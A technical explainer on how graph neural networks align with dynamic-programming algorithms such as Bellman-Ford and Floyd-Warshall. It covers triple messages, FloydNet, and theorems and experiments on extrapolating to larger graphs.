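Neural networks multiply and add real numbers, whereas Bellman-Ford adds numbers and takes minimums. Dudzik and Veličković describe both using a semiring, which is a set of values with two operations, ⊕ and ⊗. The order in which ⊕ combines values must not matter, and ⊗ must distribute over ⊕, as multiplication does over addition in 2 × (3 + 4) = 2 × 3 + 2 × 4. A semiring doesn't need subtraction or division.

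In the min-plus semiring, ⊕ is the minimum and ⊗ is ordinary addition. The values are the non-negative whole numbers and infinity. The distributive law holds here too. For example, 2 + min(3, 4) and min(2 + 3, 2 + 4) both equal 5. Shortest-path algorithms depend on this law because it lets them add the length of the last edge once, to the shortest path leading to that edge, instead of to every such path.

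A single expression now describes a step of either computation:

$$\bigoplus_{v}\ d_v \otimes w_{v \to u}$$

In the min-plus semiring, this is the smallest value of a neighbour's distance plus the weight of the connecting edge, which is the main computation in the relaxation step. With ordinary addition and multiplication, it is a weighted sum, the basic operation of a neural network layer.

### Bellman-Ford in three moves

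Dudzik and Veličković build both computations from a procedure they call the integral transform. It links four sets by three maps:

$$\text{inputs} \xleftarrow{\ i\ } \text{arguments} \xrightarrow{\ p\ } \text{messages} \xrightarrow{\ o\ } \text{outputs}$$

The procedure makes three moves:

1. Copy each input to every place that needs it. The map i specifies which input each argument copies.
2. Combine the arguments of each message with ⊗. The map p specifies which arguments belong together.
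3. Collect the messages for each output with ⊕. The map o specifies where each message goes.

The last move ignores the order of the messages but keeps duplicates, because two equal messages count twice in a sum.

One Bellman-Ford round on the four-node graph from the first section takes four distances, five edge weights and four zeros as inputs. The zeros are the weights of edges from each node to itself, which let a node keep its old distance. These self-edges bring the total to nine edges. The first move gives each edge two arguments, its own weight and the distance stored at its starting node. The second move adds them, producing nine messages. The third move takes the minimum of the messages arriving at each node.

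In round 3, node c receives 3 + 1 = 4 from a, 1 + 5 = 6 from b, and 5 + 0 = 5 from itself, so its new distance is 4. Applying the three moves at every node gives Erickson's recurrence.

A message-passing GNN has the same diagram. Its inputs are a vector for each node, a vector for each edge and one vector for the whole graph. The first step gives each edge four arguments: the sender's vector, the receiver's vector, the edge's vector and the graph's vector. The network then combines each edge's arguments into a message and collects the messages at each node.

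The correspondence between GNNs and dynamic programming is looser than their shared diagram suggests. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, a survey thesis (Crescenzi, 2024), notes that Dudzik and Veličković illustrate the link without a full formal proof. It also notes that the GNN fits the diagram only with an extra perceptron applied to the messages. Much of the learning takes place in that perceptron. The diagram specifies which values are combined but not how hard the combination is to learn, so it can't replace the sample-complexity theorem of Xu and colleagues.

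### A state for every pair, a message for every triple

The diagram is more useful for algorithms that keep their state somewhere other than on nodes. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes. It stores a number d_ij for each ordered pair and looks for a better route through some intermediate node k:

$$d_{ij} \leftarrow \min_k\,(d_{ik} + d_{kj})$$

A graph with V nodes has V² ordered pairs of nodes, so the state has V² entries. Each choice of i, j and k produces a different candidate, so there are V³ messages. A graph with four nodes has 16 stored distances and 64 candidates.

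An ordinary GNN has trouble with this even if every node can send messages to every other. The message between i and j is computed from the vectors of those two nodes and of the edge between them, but computing the candidate requires d_ik and d_kj, which belong to two other pairs. Node i's vector could in principle hold the distances from i to all the other nodes, but the vector has a fixed width and the number of distances grows with the graph.

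Some GNNs also keep each message as a new vector for its edge. Their storage then matches the algorithm, but their message formation still doesn't, because no single message combines the pairs (i, k) and (k, j). Dudzik and Veličković noticed that each message in such a network has two destinations, a node and an edge, while the map o in the network's diagram allows only one. They fixed the diagram by adding a separate message for every triple of nodes. Each triple receives the vectors of its three nodes, its three pairs and the graph, and the network then aggregates over the third node to get one vector per pair. Sending a second copy of the old messages would also have fixed the diagram, but they chose triples because many of the algorithms aggregate over an intermediate node.

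### What the triple messages gained

Dudzik and Veličković compared the two designs, which they call V² and V³, on 27 tasks from CLRS, a benchmark of textbook algorithms that tests networks on larger inputs than they trained on. Both designs used a pointer graph network (PGN) as the processor, the part of the network that runs once for each step of the algorithm. Six of the tasks are what they call edge-centric, meaning that they require predictions about edges, either in the answer or in an intermediate state. The scores below are averages over eight runs.

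| Task | V² | V³ |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common subsequence | 52.87% | 67.24% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 8.01% | 17.31% |
| Matrix chain order | 70.94% | 74.61% |
| Strongly connected components | 8.98% | 11.41% |
| Bridges | 26.02% | 25.48% |
| Kruskal's spanning tree | 43.34% | 38.42% |
| Average of the six edge-centric tasks | 35.03% | 39.08% |
| Average of the other 21 tasks | 35.37% | 36.33% |

The average gain on edge-centric tasks is about four percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from longest common subsequence and Floyd-Warshall. The other four tasks gained 0.2 points on average. Kruskal's algorithm gives its answer on edges but does not combine two pairs through a third node, so the theory gives little reason to expect a gain. The score on that task fell, but by less than the standard error of either score. The score on Bellman-Ford, which needs only node states, fell slightly,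 from 80.05% to 77.69%.

The V³ network has an extra module and does more computation, and the experiment has no control network that uses the same resources for something else. The one-point gain on the other 21 tasks suggests that the extra capacity alone doesn't explain the improvement on Floyd-Warshall. Still, 17% is a poor score for a network with the right storage and messages. A possible reason appears in an earlier test on six tasks with smaller networks, where the V³ network scored 90% on Floyd-Warshall at the training size and 9% on larger graphs, compared with 80% and 7% for V². Matching the structure helped the network fit the task at the training size but hardly helped it on larger graphs.

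Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, adopted triple messages in a stronger network, Triplet-GMPNN. It computes

$$t_{ijk} = \psi_t(h_i, h_j, h_k, e_{ij}, e_{ik}, e_{kj}, g), \qquad h_{ij} = \phi_t\big(\max_k\, t_{ijk}\big),$$

where e is an edge vector and g is the graph's vector. To save memory, each triple message has only eight numbers, and early tests showed that this width made little difference. Triplet-GMPNN scores 48.5% on Floyd-Warshall, but Ibarz and colleagues changed the training data and much else at the same time. They report that triple messages also helped on tasks where they had not expected it, and name Kruskal's algorithm as an example. This is the task on which V³ lost the most in the PGN experiment, so the effect of a match on any one task seems to depend on the rest of the network.

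Jung and Ahn (2023), in *Triplet Edge Attention for Algorithmic Reasoning*, kept computation proportional to V³ but replaced the maximum over k with attention, which takes a weighted average. When both networks used the same validation method, the average score over all CLRS tasks rose from 77.7% to 79.2%, but the score on Floyd-Warshall fell from 42.6% to 35.3%. The fall may be due to an average being a poor substitute for a minimum. It could also be due to what the network averages, which includes only the first leg of the route, the vector for (i, k). The second leg affects only the weights. The network therefore differs from Floyd-Warshall in both how it forms messages and how it combines them, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

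### Nodes that should do nothing

In a standard GNN, every node sends messages and updates its vector in every round, although most algorithms change only a few values at a time. In round 3 of the four-node example, only c's distance changes, and depth-first search has only one active node at each step. For all the other nodes, the update module has to learn to return its input unchanged, which is difficult for a perceptron. If each update multiplied a value by 1.01 instead of leaving it unchanged, the value would be 82% too large after 60 rounds.

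Ibarz and colleagues dealt with this by adding a gate that mixes the old vector with the new one. They set the gate's initial bias to −3, so the mixture starts at roughly 95% old vector and 5% new. The gate improved results when they trained a separate network for each algorithm, but worsened them when they trained a single network on all 30.

Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles*, looked for update rules that make the gate unnecessary. Their networks still update all the nodes together. The rules guarantee that the result would be the same if nodes sent and processed their messages at different times. The textbook version of Bellman-Ford, which overwrites distances one at a time, already has this freedom. For a network to have it, four conditions must hold:

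- Processing messages one by one must give the same result as combining them first. In symbols, φ(s, m ⊕ n) = φ(φ(s, m), n), where s is the node's state and m and n are messages.
- Receiving the same message twice must change nothing. A maximum satisfies this, because max(x, x) = x, but a sum does not.
- The message function must give the same result whether the network combines its inputs before or after applying it: ψ(a ⊕ b) = ψ(a) ⊕ ψ(b).
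- Whatever a node sends on after receiving two messages together must equal the combination of what it would send after receiving them separately.

The fourth is the cocycle condition of the title, which Dudzik and colleagues illustrate with addition. Say a column of a sum holds the digit 5 and receives 7 and 8. Adding both at once brings the column to 20, which leaves the digit 0 and carries 2. Adding the 7 first leaves the digit 2 and carries 1, and adding the 8 then leaves 0 and carries another 1. The final digit and the total carry are the same either way.

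Bellman-Ford meets all four conditions. Its message function adds an edge weight w, so the third condition becomes w + min(a, b) = min(w + a, w + b), the distributive law of the min-plus semiring. Dudzik and colleagues also let a node send no messages when an incoming message does not improve its current value. Without that rule, the nodes would keep sending redundant messages forever.

A GNN can meet the first, second and fourth conditions by using the maximum both as its aggregator and as its update:

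$$x_u' = \max\Big(x_u,\ \max_{v \in N(u)} \psi(x_v)\Big)$$

A node now keeps its value unless it receives a larger one, so it doesn't have to learn the identity function. However, no entry in a node's vector can ever decrease. This works for shortest paths if the network stores distances with a minus sign, because the distance estimates only get shorter. An algorithm that repeatedly raises and lowers a value would need a different encoding.

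Dudzik and colleagues tested three networks on all 30 CLRS algorithms, with six runs each and without triple messages. The first network sums its messages, the second uses the maximum for both aggregation and update, and the third adds to the second a message function designed to meet the remaining condition. Overall performance improved from the first network to the third. On algorithms in which many nodes can work in parallel, such as Bellman-Ford and Floyd-Warshall, the two networks that use a maximum generalized considerably better than the one that uses a sum. On sequential algorithms such as depth-first search, the third network often generalized better than the second or varied less between runs.

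The comparison between the sum and the maximum doesn't isolate the effect of asynchrony, because the maximum is also closer to what Bellman-Ford computes. The third network had another advantage, because the researchers chose for each task whether to give it an extra layer. It also satisfies the message condition only approximately. The exact version takes maximums inside the message function, which makes training hard because most inputs receive no gradient. The researchers therefore used a smooth approximation.

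### Path doubling

Pair states also allow an algorithm to finish in fewer rounds. Bellman-Ford extends each path by one edge per round. An algorithm that stores a distance for every pair of nodes can join two paths at a common node, so the number of edges a path can cover doubles each round.

On the four-node graph, the pair states start as the edge weights, with 0 from each node to itself and infinity where there is no edge. Each round applies the rule d_ij ← min_k(d_ik + d_kj) to all pairs at once. The table leaves out pairs with no path between them.

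| Pair | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| s→b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s→c | ∞ | 5 | 4 |
| a→c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b→a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b→c | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Round 1 finds the two-edge routes s→b→a, of length 1 + 2 = 3, and b→a→c, of length 2 + 1 = 3. Round 2 joins one of these to a single edge, which gives a distance from s to c of 3 + 1 = 4 through a, or 1 + 3 = 4 through b. Pair composition therefore finds in two rounds what Bellman-Ford finds in three.

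On such a small graph, pair composition takes fewer rounds because it starts from the edge weights, which already contain what Bellman-Ford computes in its first round. Doubling helps more on longer paths. After r rounds, pair composition covers paths of up to 2ʳ edges, so a path of 999 edges takes 10 rounds instead of 999. The two-ended search that Xu and colleagues proposed for their monster game covers paths of at most 2r edges in r rounds. Look-ahead also grows exponentially with depth in the transformer construction from the first section.

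Pair composition does more work per round than Bellman-Ford. On the four-node graph, it computes 64 sums per round, while Bellman-Ford computes five, one for each edge. With 1,000 nodes, pair composition needs a billion sums per round. But it finds the distances between all pairs of nodes, and it suits a network with few layers that can do a lot of computation in parallel within each layer.

### FloydNet

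Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, built an architecture around pair states. It keeps a vector R_ik for every ordered pair of nodes and updates it with an operation they call pivotal attention. For each possible intermediate node j, the pivot, it combines the vectors of the two legs into a key and a value:

$$\kappa_{ijk} = W_{K,L} R_{ij} + W_{K,R} R_{jk}, \qquad \nu_{ijk} = W_{V,L} R_{ij} + W_{V,R} R_{jk}$$

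The pair being updated supplies a query, q_ik = W_Q R_ik. The network compares the query with each key and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ijk} = \frac{\exp\big(q_{ik} \cdot \kappa_{ijk} / \sqrt{d_h}\big)}{\sum_{p} \exp\big(q_{ik} \cdot \kappa_{ipk} / \sqrt{d_h}\big)}, \qquad o_{ik} = \sum_j \alpha_{ijk}\, \nu_{ijk}$$

All the W matrices are learned, and d_h is the length of the query and key vectors. The rest of the layer works as in a transformer.

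AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the Edge Transformer both used pair vectors before FloydNet. According to Yu and colleagues, pivotal attention is distinctive because it uses both legs of a path, i to j and j to k, in both the key and the value. If each vector held a single distance and both value matrices were 1, the value would be d_ij + d_jk, the candidate distance that Floyd-Warshall computes.

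FloydNet considers every intermediate node, or pivot, in every layer, which makes it closer to path doubling than to Floyd-Warshall. Floyd-Warshall goes through the intermediate nodes in a fixed order, allowing paths to use one more of them at each stage.

| | Floyd-Warshall | Path doubling | FloydNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | One distance per pair | One distance per pair | One vector per pair |
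| Message | Sum of two distances | Sum of two distances | Learned combination of two vectors |
| Combination | Minimum of the old distance and one candidate | Minimum over all candidates | Weighted average over all candidates |
| Rounds for V nodes | V | About log₂ V | A chosen number of layers |

FloydNet uses a weighted average, as a transformer does, so to get close to the minimum it also has to learn large differences between attention scores or correct the error later with its perceptrons.

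Yu and colleagues prove a result that resembles path doubling. Tracing a value back through L layers, choosing one pivot each time, gives a tree with at most 2ᴸ initial pair vectors as its leaves. This bound covers only one set of pivot choices, and the output also depends on the attention weights and all the other pivots. The network also starts with a vector for every pair of nodes, whether or not an edge connects them, so the tree corresponds to a path of up to 2ᴸ edges only if the designer restricts the network to the graph's edges.

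The time per layer grows as N³d + N²d² for N nodes and vectors of length d. An optimized implementation avoids storing all N³ messages at once, so its forward pass needs memory proportional to N²d for intermediate results. At 256 nodes, the original version took about 61 times as long per training step and used about 32 times as much memory as the optimized one. The number of operations is still cubic in N, so Yu and colleagues consider the design unsuitable for graphs with millions of nodes.

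Pair states also let a network distinguish more graphs. FloydNet can distinguish the ring of six nodes in the first section from the two triangles, because connected nodes have a common neighbour in a triangle but not in the ring. Yu and colleagues prove that FloydNet can distinguish two graphs only if 2-FWL can. This is a stronger version of the Weisfeiler-Lehman test that classifies pairs of nodes instead of single nodes. FloydNet may miss some differences that 2-FWL detects, because averaging over pivots discards how many there are. If all the pivots supply the same key and value, the output is the same for three pivots as for thirty. On BREC, a set of 400 difficult pairs of graphs, FloydNet and 2-FWL distinguished the same 270. A version of FloydNet with a state for every triple of nodes distinguished 380, but its computation grows with N⁴.

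FloydNet averages 96.6% on CLRS, mostly without hints, and scores 96.2% on Floyd-Warshall, about twice Triplet-GMPNN's score. FloydNet combines messages with a weighted average, while Triplet-GMPNN takes a maximum over its triples, which is closer to the minimum that Floyd-Warshall computes. Closely matching how the algorithm combines values therefore can't be essential for this task. The two networks also differ in depth and training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the pair states.

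The standard dynamic program for the travelling salesman problem has subproblems for subsets of cities, but FloydNet has states only for pairs. Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet on random instances of up to 100 cities, with arbitrary distances, and tested it on instances of 101 to 200. Given ten attempts at each, it found an optimal tour in 99.8% of cases, while Linkern, a widely used heuristic, found one in 38.8%. On a subset chosen to contain fewer instances with several optimal tours, the figures were 92.6% and 15.7%. The mismatch with the standard dynamic program was therefore a poor guide to whether the network could learn the problem.

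## Why a match can carry a network to larger graphs than it was trained on

A network can learn from few examples and still fail on larger graphs. The sample-complexity theorem of Xu and colleagues assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. If that distribution contains only graphs of up to 20 nodes, the theorem doesn't constrain the network's answers on any larger graph. A function that gave correct distances on those graphs and zero on all larger ones would satisfy the definition of learnability. Their shortest-path experiment had the same limit, since every game had ten monsters in both training and testing.

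A GNN can run on a larger graph than it was trained on because it applies the same modules to every node and edge. A perceptron built for a list of 20 nodes cannot, because it has no inputs for the other 980 nodes of a graph of 1,000. A larger graph may still give the GNN's modules numbers outside the range of the training data. Its distances may be longer, and a sum over 50 neighbours is usually larger than a sum over five. The GNN's success then depends on what its perceptrons compute from those numbers.

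### Linear modules and built-in non-linear steps

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies this question for perceptrons with ReLU units. Such a unit either outputs zero or passes its input on. Along a straight line away from the origin, each unit of a two-layer perceptron switches between these states at most once. After the last switch, the perceptron's output is a linear function of the distance along that line. For very wide two-layer perceptrons trained by gradient descent, the paper proves that the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance of the order of 1/ε.

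Suppose a perceptron learns x² from inputs between 0 and 2, and beyond 2 it continues in a straight line with slope 4, the slope of x² at 2. At x = 10 it gives 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 instead of 100, and more examples between 0 and 2 would not correct this.

When the target is linear, however, a wide perceptron provably learns it everywhere if the training inputs are diverse enough, which roughly means that they extend in every direction. Without that diversity, several linear functions may fit the examples. If every training edge has weight 1, for instance, d + w and d + 1 fit a message module's examples equally well.

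These results led Xu, Zhang and colleagues to a hypothesis they call linear algorithmic alignment. Suppose a network would compute the target exactly if suitable linear functions replaced its perceptron modules. The hypothesis is that some training set from a limited range of inputs is then enough for the network to learn the target on all inputs. This requires a stricter match than the original definition, because the architecture or the input features have to supply every non-linear step. For example, the squared difference (x − y)² is easy to learn by the original definition, but it isn't linear, so a module that learns it from small numbers will fail on large ones.

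For shortest paths, the non-linear step is the minimum. With a minimum aggregator, the message module only has to learn d + w, which is linear. A maximum aggregator would also work, because the smallest of several numbers is minus the largest of their negatives, and a linear module can change a sign. With a sum aggregator, the modules have to compute the minimum themselves, for example through the exponentials and logarithms of the first section, and their approximations of these functions become linear outside the training range.

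Finding a graph's maximum degree, the largest number of neighbours any node has, needs two aggregators. A sum that counts 1 for each neighbour gives every node's degree, and a maximum over the nodes gives the answer. If a sum replaces that maximum, the network can be right on small graphs and wrong on larger ones, even for rings, where the answer is always 2. If each node contributes 0.2, the total is 2 for a ring of ten nodes but 20 for a ring of 100. The final module could correct this by dividing by the number of nodes, but it would then have to learn a nonlinear function.

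In the experiments, networks with the appropriate minimum or maximum extrapolated well on both tasks, and networks that used a sum instead did not. The choice mattered much less on test graphs that resembled the training graphs, so testing only on such graphs would not have revealed most of the difference. Input features can help in the same way. In a task about bodies moving under gravity, the networks extrapolated better when their inputs included a suitable non-linear function of the positions and masses.

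For maximum degree, Xu, Zhang and colleagues also prove that a wide one-layer GNN learns the function on all graphs if the nodes have identical features and the training graphs vary enough in their largest and smallest degrees and in how many nodes have them. Training on rings alone doesn't meet this condition. Every node in a ring has degree 2, so a network that always outputs 2 fits every ring. They have no such theorem for shortest paths. The hypothesis also doesn't cover every network that extrapolates. FloydNet, for example, uses a weighted average instead of the minimum and still does well on larger graphs, although such averages tend to become less sharp as the number of nodes grows.

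### A Bellman-Ford step with five parameters

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove the missing result for a GNN with a minimum aggregator. They start with a network that has only five parameters:

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(w_2 \min_{u \in N(v)} \sigma\big(W_{11}\,x_u + W_{12}\,e_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

Here x_u is the distance stored at node u, e_uv is the weight of the edge between u and v, and σ is the ReLU function. The neighbours of v again include v itself, at the end of an edge of weight zero. The network computes a relaxation step if

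$$w_2 W_{11} = 1, \qquad w_2 W_{12} = 1, \qquad w_2 b_1 + b_2 = 0.$$

Setting the three weights to 1 and both biases to 0 is the obvious solution, but there are many others. One is W₁₁ = W₁₂ = 2, w₂ = 0.5, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = −1.5. In round 3 of the example in the first section, node c compares 4, 5 and 6. The inner part of the network turns these into 11, 13 and 15. The minimum is 11, and 0.5 × 11 − 1.5 = 4, which is the correct value.

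The weights must also be positive. With W₁₁ = W₁₂ = w₂ = −1 and b₁ = b₂ = 100, all three equations hold, but the inner values for node c are 96, 95 and 94. The minimum is 94, so the network returns 100 − 94 = 6, the longest candidate distance instead of the shortest. The bias b₁ must not be negative, because the inner ReLU would then output zero for short distances.

Eight small training graphs are enough to determine the parameters. Four have a single edge of weight a, with 0 stored at the source and a large number β at the other end. The correct new distance there is 0 + a, which tests how the network uses edge weights. The other four are two-edge paths after one round of Bellman-Ford. The middle node stores a and the last edge has weight 0, so the correct new distance at the end is a + 0, which tests how the network uses stored distances. The value of a varies between the graphs because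 each ReLU can be on or off and the examples have to cover every combination.

If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these eight graphs, then on any graph its output lies between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε, where x is the correct result of one step. For example, training errors below 0.0005 guarantee an error of at most 1% of x plus 0.01. The test graph can have any number of nodes, because the network uses the same five parameters at every node and takes a minimum over any number of neighbours.

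### Counting non-zero parameters

A GNN of ordinary size could fit a few small graphs in countless ways, most of them useless elsewhere. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty for every parameter that isn't zero. The network has L layers, its modules are perceptrons with m layers each, and it has to learn K steps of Bellman-Ford, with L at least K. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{v} \big|h_v - x_v\big| + \eta\,\lVert \theta \rVert_0,$$

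where x_v is now the correct distance after K steps, the sum runs over the M nodes of the training graphs that have a finite stored distance, and ‖θ‖₀ is the number of non-zero parameters.

The proof begins by counting how many parameters Bellman-Ford needs. A single-edge path forces every layer of every update module to have at least one non-zero entry, or no signal would get through. That takes mL parameters. Another training graph forces K of the message modules to use both the stored distance and the edge weight. Each of these needs one entry in each of its m layers and a second entry in its first layer, which adds mK + K. The total is

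$$mL + mK + K.$$

With two steps, two GNN layers and two-layer modules, this is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Ten parameters are also enough to run the algorithm without error, so the lowest possible loss is 10η.

An eleventh parameter would raise the loss by at least η above this minimum. Using fewer than ten wouldn't lower the loss either. The theorem requires η to be less than 1/(20M) in this case, so all ten parameters together add less to the loss than an error of one half at a single training node. If ε is smaller than η, any network whose loss is within ε of the minimum therefore has exactly ten non-zero parameters, in the places where Bellman-Ford requires them.

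Such a network reduces to a chain with one number per node:

$$\bar h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)} \big\{\bar h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, e_{uv}\big\}$$

The rest of the training set consists of paths with K + 1 edges, of which at most two have non-zero weight. These paths force the factors μ and ν to values that give the right distances, but they don't fix the scale of the intermediate values. With two steps, for example, the network still runs Bellman-Ford if the first layer stores every distance doubled and the second layer halves it before adding the next edge.

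The main theorem then guarantees, for every node of every graph,

$$(1 - M\epsilon)\,x_v \le h_v \le (1 + M\epsilon)\,x_v.$$

The conditions on ε and η imply that Mε is below 1/20 in the example, so any network that meets them is at most 5% off. The test graph can be any graph whose edge weights are non-negative and sum to less than β. Unlike the results of Xu, Zhang and colleagues, the theorem doesn't require very wide networks.

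### Training with and without the penalty

Gradient descent can't minimize the number of non-zero parameters directly, because that number doesn't change when a parameter changes slightly. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values (an L1 penalty), which tends to drive unneeded parameters to zero. They used a squared-error loss and trained a two-layer GNN, with 64 hidden units per module, on two steps of Bellman-Ford. To make training easier, they added eight more paths to the training set.

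The test set contained 200 graphs, including rings of three and four nodes, complete graphs of up to 200 nodes, and random graphs in which half of all possible edges were present. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. The penalized network's loss was low enough to meet the conditions of the theorem, and its weights had the predicted pattern. In the first layer, the weights on distances and edges converged to the same number a, and in the second they converged to 1/a and 1.

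In a second test, Nerem and colleagues used sparse random graphs in which each node had about five neighbours. They also applied each trained network three times in a row, feeding its output back in, to compute six steps. The table gives the average relative errors.

| Test | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no penalty | 2.02% | 2.42% | 1.83% |
| Two steps, with penalty | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.35% |
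| Six steps, no penalty | 6.17% | 8.81% | 9.51% |
| Six steps, with penalty | 0.22% | 0.29% | 0.41% |

On these graphs, the network without the penalty was only about 2% off after two steps, and its error did not grow with the number of nodes, so the architecture alone was enough for rough size generalization. The penalty mattered more on the first test set, perhaps because that set contained dense graphs. A minimum over 199 neighbours picks the most underestimated message, and with five neighbours there are fewer bad messages to pick from. The penalty also mattered when the network ran repeatedly: three passes multiplied the unpenalized network's error by three to five, while the penalized network's error stayed below half a percent.

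### Covering all graphs with finitely many examples

The parameter-counting argument applies only to Bellman-Ford. Wittig and colleagues give a more general argument, based on the idea that limiting how quickly a function can change also limits its error between training examples.

Take inputs between 0 and 10, and suppose that neither the target nor the network ever changes faster than its input. If the examples are spaced so that every input lies within 0.1 of one, then moving from an input to the nearest example changes the target by at most 0.1 and the network's output by at most 0.1. The error at the input is therefore at most 0.2 larger than the error at the example. In general, for a network f, a target f* and an example xᵢ within distance r of x,

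$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le (B_f + B_*)\,r + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)|.$$

Here B_f and B_* are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the network and the target function can change. For a perceptron, multiplying the norms of its weight matrices gives a valid bound. The training loss includes the penalty η · ReLU(B_f − B_*), which is zero unless B_f exceeds B_*. A cover is a set of examples that comes within r of every possible input.

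The guarantee holds for every input, but its conditions are strict. For a maximum error of 0.1 in the example above, the constants in the proof require 600 training inputs and an average training error below 1/18,000. The average has to be this small because a large error on one input would raise the average over 600 inputs only slightly.

Finitely many examples can cover graphs of every size because a node's output in a K-layer GNN depends only on what lies within K edges of it, and because a minimum doesn't depend on how many messages arrive. Suppose one node receives the messages 4, 5 and 6, and another receives 4, 4.1, 5, 5.9 and 6. Every message in either set is within 0.1 of a message in the other, so the two minimums can't differ by more than 0.1. If the input features are bounded, every possible neighbourhood, even one with a million nodes, is close to one in some finite set. Wittig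 and colleagues prove this for minimum and maximum aggregators, and prove similar results for averages and suitably normalized sums.

An ordinary sum, by contrast, can compute a node's degree, which has no upper limit. Any measure of distance on which the degree changes at a limited rate must keep nodes of different degrees at least a fixed distance apart, so no finite set of examples covers them all. A network can still learn the degree. The maximum-degree network of Xu, Zhang and colleagues sums over neighbours and provably extrapolates. Wittig and colleagues call their conditions necessary in their 2026 ICML abstract, but they prove only that the conditions are sufficient.

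### Knapsack, PageRank and spanning trees

Any algorithm that a GNN with a suitable aggregator can represent in a fixed number of layers fits this framework. K steps of Bellman-Ford fit, and so does knapsack once it is rewritten as a shortest-path problem. Wittig and colleagues create a node (i, j) for the state in which i items have been considered and the packed items have a total weight of j. Leaving out the next item follows an edge of weight 0, and taking it follows an edge whose weight is minus the item's value. In the knapsack example from the second section, taking both items leads from (0, 0) through (1, 2) to (2, 5), with a total edge weight of −3 − 4 = −7. The length of the shortest path is the best total value with its sign reversed.

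For a bounded number of items, the guarantee extends to arbitrarily large capacities. The networks of Požgaj and colleagues instead generalized better to extra items than to a larger capacity. This is partly because the theory assumes a graph whose edges already connect the right table entries, whereas their networks had to find those entries.

Wittig and colleagues use PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them, to argue that a fixed number of rounds can be enough for graphs of any size. If every round shrinks the remaining error by a factor of 0.85, then 29 rounds bring it below 1%, however many pages there are. However, their printed formula divides by the degree of the node receiving the scores, whereas standard PageRank divides by the degree of the node sending them. The printed formula also starts every node at 1, and since an average of ones is 1, every score stays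 at 1. The argument about rounds still holds for any process that shrinks errors this way, but Bellman-Ford isn't one, because a distant node gets no distance estimate until a path from the source reaches it.

A standard GNN cannot solve some other problems, however it is trained. Wittig and colleagues prove that without a mark on the source node, no such network can approximate shortest-path distances. On a ring of six identical nodes, all node vectors are the same in every round, so the network must give every node the same answer, but the true distances from the source are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Marking the source solves this problem.

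The total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the lightest set of edges that connects all the nodes, is harder. For example, two graphs each have six nodes and an edge between every pair. In the first, the edges of weight 1 form a ring, and in the second, they form two separate triangles. All other edges have weight 10. Every node in both graphs has two edges of weight 1 and three of weight 10, so a standard GNN gives both graphs the same answer. The correct answers are 5 for the ring and 4 + 10 = 14 for the triangles, which need an edge of weight 10 to join them.

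Marking one node would separate these two graphs, but Wittig and colleagues prove that one mark isn't enough for spanning trees in general. An architecture that marks each node in turn and combines the results can approximate the cost, but it has to process the graph once for every node.

They also trained and tested a network without the mark. Its error score on random graphs of 64 nodes was 0.97, compared with 0.0035 for a network with the mark. The score is the error divided by one more than the correct distance. The unmarked network also had a much higher training loss, so it did poorly even on the graphs it was trained on.

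### Learning from K + 1 paths

The covering argument shows that a good training set exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues explicitly construct one with only K + 1 paths. Each path has K edges, and only the answer at its last node counts. For K = 2, the three paths are as follows.

| Value stored at the source | First edge | Second edge | Correct answer |
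|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | x |
| 0 | x | 0 | x |
| 0 | 0 | x | x |

Each path tests a single factor, the number by which the network multiplies either the source's value or the weight of one edge on the way to the output. All three factors should be 1. Reducing the errors on the paths pushes the factors up towards 1, while the penalty pushes every parameter towards zero. Biases and negative weights don't help the network fit the paths, so the penalty shrinks them until they have little effect.

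The penalty is again a sum of absolute values, so gradient descent can minimize it directly. A network weight that acts on a new edge counts once in the sum, while one that acts on stored distances in the k-th message module counts k times, because the source's value and the weights of k − 1 earlier edges all pass through it. If the loss is within ε ≤ 1/2 of its minimum, the network's error on any graph is at most ε(x + 1), where x is the correct K-step distance.

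The formal theorem requires the penalty's strength η to be at least 2K·exp(m(K² + 3K)), which is about 1.9 billion for two steps and two-layer modules. The value x on the training paths then has to be at least 93 billion. Wittig and colleagues note that removing the biases, or including the paths at two different scales, would make the exponential bound on η unnecessary. The theorem also limits each message to carrying one number to the aggregator.

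The experiments used η = 0.1, x = 50 and messages of 16 numbers in the first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The networks still extrapolated well. The table shows error scores for two steps on a mixture of random, star-shaped, complete and path-based graphs, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | 64 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted absolute values | 0.0032 | 0.0033 |
| Ordinary absolute values (L1) | 0.0061 | 0.0056 |
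| L2 | 0.0336 | 0.0369 |

The weighted penalty gave the lowest error, but the error with ordinary L1 was only slightly higher. The L2 results varied so much between runs that their averages mean little. On two real citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, the error was about 0.008.

### More nodes and more steps

All of these guarantees hold only for a fixed number of steps. A two-step network that meets the conditions gives nearly correct two-step distances on a graph of a million nodes, but a node three edges from the source still appears unreachable. In their 2025 abstract, Nerem and colleagues describe the networks as exactly implementing Bellman-Ford. In the version published in 2026, they state more narrowly that a network with a nearly minimal loss computes "K-step shortest path distances" with a small error.

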